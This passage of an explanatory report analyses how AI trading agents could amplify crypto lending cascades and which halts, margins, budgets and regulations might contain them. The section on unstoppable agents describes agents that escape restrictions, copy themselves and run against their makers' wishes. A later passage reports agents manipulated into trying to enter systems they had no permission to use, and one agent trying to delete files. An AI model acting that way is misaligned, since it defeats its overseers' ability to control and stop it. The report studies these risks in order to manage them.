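Reversal also works better for a theft than for a cascade. The DAO's ether was in a known place, and most people agreed that it belonged to the investors. After a cascade, the money has usually passed between many owners. A borrower's collateral may have gone to a bot, then to an exchange and then to a buyer who paid a fair price, and returning it to the borrower would mean taking it from that buyer.

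Conventional exchanges can cancel trades, but they have to decide which ones. After the 2010 flash crash, they cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the sudden fall, so a sale at a price 59% lower still stood. CME Group (2010) called for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling or repricing such trades.

### Who should be able to stop a contract?

A contract that someone can stop depends on that person being honest, competent and available. If nobody can stop it, its errors stay in place. A bet between two strangers may reasonably have no stop, since a mistake harms only the two of them. A large lending program needs one much more, but stopping it can also strand far more people.

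Article 36 of the EU's Data Act requires a way to stop smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, such as one that gives an insurer a tractor's sensor data in return for payment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, sellers of such contracts, and businesses that deploy them for others, must provide a safe way to terminate or interrupt them. They must also control access, archive the code and transaction data, and make sure the contract matches the agreement. The article doesn't cover lending programs or exchanges unless they also carry out data-sharing agreements, so it would do little to stop a financial cascade.

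The EU's smart-contract requirements, set out in Article 36 of the Data Act, may not last long. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws (McDermott, *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*, 2025). Taylor Wessing reports that the proposal would remove the requirements, and Frankfurt School (2026) supports deleting Article 36 because it considers the article impracticable. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* instead describes the change as replacing the current duty with a link to harmonised standards.

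The proposal was not yet law in late October 2026, so Article 36 still applied. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on their position, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the Council would now negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. The proposal's treatment of Article 36 has attracted little attention. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* lists five particularly significant changes to the Data Act, none of which concerns smart contracts.

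### Agents that nobody can switch off

An AI agent with its own money could raise the same dilemma. Marino and Juels (2026) warn in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that such an agent might keep operating against its makers' wishes, because no bank controls its funds. A harmful contract it had created could also outlast the agent. They acknowledge that the danger has limits, since stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens and exchanges can refuse to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

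Allen and colleagues share the concern and call such systems "unstoppable autonomous agents". They write that somebody could deploy one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself elsewhere. In experiments, models had copied themselves on the same machine, but in the August 2026 version of their survey they write that copying onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". Models could do many parts of that task but not all of it. Juels co-edited the survey, so the two warnings are not independent.

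Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, deliberately deploys agents that have their own wallets and pay for their own computing. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes them as agents that no human can intervene to stop. But they still depend on people who sell them computing power. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* notes that some have died out under market pressure.

In a cascade, an agent without an off switch would mainly be a problem for anyone trying to stop it directly. A trading halt would still work, because the exchange would refuse the agent's orders along with everyone else's. A backstop could take over the agent's failing positions without its consent, though neither measure would stop it from trading elsewhere.

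### Matching the response to the cascade

A backstop does much less against a common shock than against a chain reaction. In the earlier example of a crash caused mainly by bad news, initial sales were $90 million and λ was only 0.1. Absorbing 63% of the selling in later rounds would reduce total sales only from $100 million to about $93 million. To do more, the backstop would have to absorb some of the first $90 million, and the price may never recover.

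Halts have the same weakness. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a US advisory committee thought the five-second halt had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news. A longer halt gives people time to read the news, but if the news is bad, they still have a reason to sell. Vereckey quotes Chen as seeing "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the March 2020 halts, when the pandemic was a real reason for prices to fall.

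A false price is also a common shock, but people can correct it. Stopping the contracts before they act on it may prevent nearly all the damage, and reversal is more practical because the error is easy to prove.

| Response | Chain reaction | Real bad news | False price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Gives buyers time to arrive | Mostly delays the fall | Helps if contracts stop using the price too |
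| Contract pause | Stops further forced sales, but may strand other contracts | Spares borrowers for now, but lenders may lose more | Works well if it comes in time |
| Backstop | Works well while its money lasts | May lose heavily | Can return the positions after the correction |
| Closing winners' positions | Avoids market sales at the winners' expense | Covers the shortfall at the winners' expense | Closes sound positions by mistake |
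| Reversal | Takes assets from innocent buyers | Has no error to correct | Can work if few people received the money |

During a cascade, people may not know which column applies. Garcia Seuma's estimate of λ for the October 2025 crash was published ten months after the crash. A short halt is therefore a sensible first response on a market that allows one. It does little harm if it proves unnecessary, and it gives people time to check whether the prices are real. Pausing withdrawals for days or taking winners' profits does much more harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

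## Which rules set in advance would keep cascades small?

Requiring borrowers to keep larger safety margins and slowing forced sales would probably do the most to keep a chain reaction small. Spending limits on AI agents are cheaper and easier to introduce but achieve much less when thousands of agents act at once. Nobody seems to have tested any of these rules against a cascade of AI agents in a real market, so the evidence comes from small experiments, simulations and arithmetic.

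### Limits on a single agent

In late 2025, two AI agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, at a cost of $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026) use this incident in *Agent Contracts* to argue that people should set limits on an agent before it starts work.

An agent contract specifies what an agent receives for one task, what it must deliver, which tools it may use, how much it may consume, how long it has, what counts as success and what ends the work early. Despite the name, it doesn't move money between two parties. The limits might be 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work, $5 in other costs and 100,000 text tokens (the fragments of words by which AI companies charge, not digital coins). A monitor outside the agent checks consumption after each step and stops the agent when it reaches any limit.

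An agent could exceed its budget by creating sub-agents that have budgets of their own. Suppose an agent may spend $1,000 and creates three sub-agents with the same limit, each of which creates three more. The last nine agents could together spend $9,000. Ye and Tan therefore require that the sub-agents' budgets total no more than the parent's. The parent also keeps 10–15% in reserve. With $1,000, it might hold back $100 and give three sub-agents $300 each. If one of them finishes after spending $200, the remaining $100 returns to the reserve.

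In the main experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it. The pair attempted every problem twice, once with a budget of 50,000 text tokens and at most three rounds, and once with no token budget and up to six rounds. The tighter limits cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. A few very long runs probably account for much of the saving, because use without a budget varied enormously. The budget's own contribution is also unclear, because the agents without one were allowed twice as many rounds. With the tighter limits, the agents solved 37 problems instead of 42. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment is too small to rule out a real loss.

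To test the rule for sub-agents, Ye and Tan had a coordinating agent divide its budget among three others, which researched 50 topics. The coordinating agent never handed out more than it had, but the software was designed to prevent that. However, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. AI companies report a call's total token use only when the call ends, so the monitor can block the next call but can't interrupt one already running.

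An agent's spending is easier to control than its computation. A smart contract that holds the agent's money can check each payment against the remaining budget before sending it, so the agent can't overspend. But none of Ye and Tan's experiments involved payments or markets. The closest economic evidence comes from the Beer Game, where a fixed budget blocked panic orders and cut one model's costs by a quarter.

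Tight limits can also make agents' work worse. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while those with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%.

Other limits restrict what an agent may do, regardless of how much it spends. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its consultation draft from June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests giving agents and their sub-agents only the access they need, and requiring human approval for transactions above a certain value. In tests at a large life insurer, described in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

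An approval limit has to cover total spending as well as single payments. If the rule only requires a person's approval for single payments above $10,000, an agent can spend $50,000 in ten payments of $5,000 without asking, perhaps without intending to avoid the rule.

The bigger problem for cascades is that many small holdings can cause harm together. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each agent held only 300 shares, but 400 agents together held enough to crash the price. A spending limit wouldn't have stopped them, because they were selling. A limit on sales would help, but it could also keep an owner from getting out of a falling investment quickly. An agent that may sell only 50 shares an hour needs six hours to sell 300.

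### Larger margins and staggered limits

Larger collateral margins reduce D, the amount of forced selling that each price fall triggers. Suppose a borrower deposits $10,000 of ether with a program that counts 80% of its value. If the program lends $7,500, a fall of just over 6% forces a sale. If it lends only $6,000, the price has to fall by more than 25%. But with this larger margin, a borrower who needs $7,500 must deposit $12,500 of ether instead of $10,000.

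The market benefits from the gap between the most that people can borrow and the debt at which the program sells their collateral. If a program counted only 70% of the collateral's value and let people borrow that full amount, its lenders would be safer, but a small fall in price would still force sales.

Lenders should build up margins in calm periods, because a margin increase during a crash can cause the sales it was meant to prevent. Suppose someone owes $7,000 against $10,000 of ether, and ether falls by 8%. With 80% of the collateral counted, the health factor is 1.05 and the program sells nothing. If the program reacts to the fall by counting only 75%, the health factor drops to 0.99 and the program sells the collateral.

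Support for larger margins comes mostly from this kind of reasoning, because the comparison of older and newer lending programs couldn't separate the effect of stricter limits from the effect of faster blockchains.

Staggering the limits is another remedy. Suppose a market has $50 million of loans, and every $10 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. In one version, all the loans reach their limits after a 15% fall. In the other, the limits are spread evenly between 5% and 25%, so the average margin is the same. The table shows the total fall in price after bad news of different sizes.

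| Fall caused by the news | Total fall, all limits at 15% | Total fall, limits from 5% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| 14% | 14.0% | 17.0% |
| 16% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Staggering removes the sudden jump between 14% and 16%, but it makes moderate falls worse because some borrowers reach their limits earlier. In a severe fall, everyone's collateral goes on sale either way. Staggered sales also give buyers more time to arrive, which the calculation leaves out. But staggering seems to make losses more predictable rather than much smaller, so it can't replace larger margins.

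### Slower and batched trading

An exchange can lower k, the price impact of each dollar sold, by collecting orders for a short time and executing them together at one price. Many stock exchanges already open and close the day with an auction of this kind.

Selling in batches gives buyers time to arrive, as the five-second halt in E-mini futures does, but it happens all the time rather than only in an emergency. Everything in a batch also sells at the same price, so an oracle can't pick up an unusually low price from the last few trades.

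Batching also slows a cascade, because with one auction a minute, ten rounds of forced sales take about ten minutes rather than a few seconds. This gives borrowers time to add collateral, but lenders have to wait too, and their collateral may lose value in the meantime. If no new buyers arrive, batching delays the fall in prices but doesn't prevent it.

Simulations support slowing trading down, though not batching in particular. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, spreading out the agents' decisions over time prevented most crashes with 400 agents but hardly any with 600. Slower trading therefore seems to raise the number of agents needed for a crash without ruling one out.

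### Different models and data

Correlated behaviour, ρ, is harder to reduce by rule. The experiments described earlier suggest that the obvious rule, requiring financial firms to use AI models from different companies, may help little.

To make the market more varied, the rule might also require some firms to use worse models, since better models tended to behave more alike. No firm would want to volunteer, and a regulator would struggle to justify choosing one.

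Using different data sources looks more promising against false readings. Suppose a contract takes the middle value from five price feeds, each of which is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, three or more feeds will be wrong at once in only about one in 100,000 readings. If all five feeds copy the same exchange, the contract will get a wrong price once in 100 readings. A rule would therefore have to cover where the suppliers get their data as well as how many suppliers there are. Extra feeds cost money and may delay updates, and they don't help when the bad news is true.

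### A separate economy for agents

Governments and companies could try to keep cascades from reaching the human economy instead of making them smaller. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds such agents.

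Economies of AI agents can be classified by whether anyone planned them and by their permeability, or how easily events in the agents' markets affect the human economy and vice versa.

| | Permeable | Largely sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A market built for agents, where they can also deal freely with people and companies | A test market with its own money |
| Emergent | Agents gradually join existing markets | Agents mostly trade with one another because dealing with people is impractical |

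Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent, permeable economy unless someone intervenes, meaning that agents will take part in the existing economy. The x402 payments described earlier fit that forecast, since agents make them in stablecoins that people can exchange for dollars.

One way to reduce permeability would be to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold 100 million units, officially worth $1 each, and an exchange converts at most 1 million units a day. If the agents' market crashed, they could withdraw only $1 million a day to cover their losses, rather than converting everything at once.

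The currency could also help agents settle conflicts. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One assistant gives way in return for agent currency from the other, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", in which markets would direct agents' work towards a shared goal.

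A serious weakness of a separate currency is that agents affect the world through more than money. If agents that book trucks stop working after a crash, the deliveries stop too, whatever currency the agents use. Owners might also trade the currency unofficially to avoid the daily limit. A business that earned agent currency would need dollars to pay its staff, so a strict limit would discourage it from dealing with agents at all. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless.

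They also point out that no single actor controls permeability, which results from many people's choices. If one shopping platform accepts only a restricted agent currency and its rival accepts dollars, most customers will probably use the rival. Each platform therefore has a reason to stay open, even if all of them would be safer with restrictions. Nobody has tested the proposal in a working economy.

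### Identities, records and joint tests

A limit on each agent does little if its owner can create a hundred agents. The FSB draft recommends giving every agent an individual identifier, but to enforce a limit across all of an owner's agents, an exchange would also need to know which agents belong to the same owner. Today's open registries don't reliably show this. Checking owners' identities would fix part of the problem, but it would reduce privacy and add paperwork.

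Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans to work with companies and other regulators on a framework for agents in finance. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the framework will cover agents' identity, the authority their users give them, accountability and how they carry out transactions. The framework is still a plan, so there is nothing to evaluate yet.

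Records would help investigators work out what happened. The FSB suggests recording an agent's transactions, the data and tools it used, its reasoning at each decision and the outcome. The recorded reasoning is the least reliable part, because a model may describe different steps from the ones it followed, according to research the FSB mentions.

Combined records could be even more useful before a crash. If exchanges and lenders reported the prices at which they would force sales, a regulator could map these limits across the whole market, which researchers have lacked the data to do. Publishing the map would be risky, since an attacker could push the price towards the largest cluster of limits. A regulator could keep it confidential, but would then have to collect data from exchanges in many countries.

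Testing agents one at a time can't show what they will do together. In a joint stress test, a regulator could put copies of many firms' agents into a simulated market, expose them to a false headline or a large sale, and measure how much more selling followed. Firms might refuse to share their agents for fear of revealing their strategies. The results could also go out of date quickly. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' behaviour can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

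The FSB recommends testing how agents interact, and suggests exercises involving many firms and their AI suppliers. The nearest existing example is a British library of scenarios for such exercises. In one scenario from its 2026 edition, a criminal uses AI agents to create fake staff accounts at a financial firm, then steals data and money. This scenario would test firms' security, but not whether their own agents would all sell at once.

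### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The FSB published the final version of its guidance on 15 October 2026. The table summarises its twelve practices, based on DIGIT's list.

| Practice | What a financial firm should do |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Match its use of AI to its aims and the risks it is willing to take |
| Governance | Decide who is responsible for AI |
| Risk management | Add AI to its existing risk controls and record where it uses AI |
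| Adaptability | Update its oversight as AI changes |
| Risk assessment | Assess each use before it starts and while it continues |
| Selection | Choose AI systems that suit the task and its risks |
| Data | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
| Explainability | Understand how a system produces results, or add other controls |
| Performance | Test and monitor systems regularly |
| Human oversight | Match supervision to the system's risk and autonomy |
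| Cyber security | Prepare for attacks that involve AI |
| Outside suppliers | Manage its dependence on AI companies |

The FSB's final version is stricter about agents than its June draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Dropping that suggestion is an improvement because controls designed for employees assume common sense that agents may lack.

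The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* links the consultation to growing concern about cyber security, prompted partly by Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model. This concern may help explain why the guidance is more specific about attacks than about market cascades.

### Can rules for single firms prevent a shared risk?

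The FSB's June draft warned that firms using the same models or data could behave alike and worsen a crisis, and that several agents could interact in unexpected ways. But nearly all its advice concerns what an individual firm should do about its own systems.

A change by one lender may not be enough to keep a cascade small. Suppose 100 identical lenders share a market in which λ is 0.9, so by the branching formula an initial forced sale of $10 million grows to $100 million. If one lender halves the forced selling that each price fall triggers among its borrowers, λ drops to 0.8955 and total sales fall only to about $96 million. If all 100 do so, λ drops to 0.45 and total sales fall to about $18 million.

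A lender that is cautious on its own loses customers to less cautious rivals and barely makes the market safer. Voluntary guidance doesn't solve that problem. It also lets each firm decide how much risk to accept, and a sensible firm may ignore losses to people and firms it doesn't deal with.

A compulsory rule applied to each firm separately could still work. All 100 lenders could follow the same margin rule without coordinating or knowing one another's positions. But whoever sets the margin has to look at the whole market, just as a limit on each factory's pollution depends on how many factories share the river.

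Regulators aren't yet ready to set such rules for AI agents. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that many financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the risks. The FCA published examples of good practice on 19 October 2026 but proposed no new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The FCA expects each firm to apply existing rules to its own AI and to know how much it relies on a single model. Knowing this should help if that model stops working, but a firm can't tell from its own records how many other firms would sell on the same headline.

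### Who could impose rules on an open network?

Regulators can order a licensed bank to raise its margin requirements, but anyone can put a new lending program on a public blockchain. If an established program becomes stricter, borrowers can move to a less strict copy. The other rules have similar gaps.

| Rule | Who could impose it | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Wallet companies, brokerages and card issuers | Use a wallet without limits |
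| Larger margins | Regulators for licensed lenders, token holders for lending programs | Borrow from a less strict program |
| Batched trading | Exchanges | Trade on a faster exchange |
| Different models | Regulators, for licensed firms | Choose models that differ only in name |
| Separate currency | Several governments acting together | Exchange it unofficially |
| Verified identities | Stablecoin issuers and exchanges | Use somebody else's identity |

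Rules are most practical when they apply to companies that many agents depend on. A stablecoin issuer, for example, can control which addresses use its tokens, and regulators can reach the issuer because it keeps dollars in ordinary banks. A rule that only verified addresses may hold a major stablecoin would therefore affect lending programs that no regulator could shut down directly. It would also exclude many harmless users and give a few companies much power. Some agents would switch to tokens without an issuer, though these tokens' unstable prices would make them inconvenient for everyday payments.

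Lenders can also protect themselves by refusing collateral they consider unsafe, such as tokens from a program with thin margins, which could become worthless if that program failed. If the large lending programs refused such tokens, programs with thin margins would become less attractive.

### The case against early restrictions

Purchases have transaction costs besides the price, such as the time spent finding a supplier, bargaining and checking the result. AI agents could make these costs so small that people could buy things that aren't worth the trouble today. Restrictions introduced too early might prevent such markets from developing, without anyone noticing the loss.

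Financial firms already report large savings from AI. In one of the FSB's case studies, an insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment. Staff used to take one to three days on each, and AI now drafts one in about 45 seconds. The FSB also considers it risky not to adopt AI, because a firm may become less competitive and worse at detecting cyber threats. The firms' examples are self-reported and mostly concern office work, so they don't show what agents would save by trading with one another.

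Some restrictions would clearly cost too much. Suppose agents make 10 million purchases a year and save $2 on each, or $20 million in total. Having a person approve every purchase, at $3 each, would cost $30 million, which is more than the savings. But if only one purchase in a thousand were large enough to need approval, the cost would fall to $30,000. The insurer also kept human review of each draft.

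The argument against early restrictions is strong for universal approval and a separate currency, which would be burdensome and have uncertain benefits. It is much weaker for spending limits, verified owners and basic records, which leave most transactions alone and are harder to add later. The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI before deciding who was responsible for it, and National Law Review reports that assigning responsibility afterwards left gaps in accountability.

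Larger margins fall somewhere in between. They make borrowing more expensive every day to prevent losses in a rare crash. Nobody has measured λ for the whole market well enough to say how large margins should be. But lenders don't have to wait for AI agents before raising them, since fixed programs already force billions of dollars of sales.
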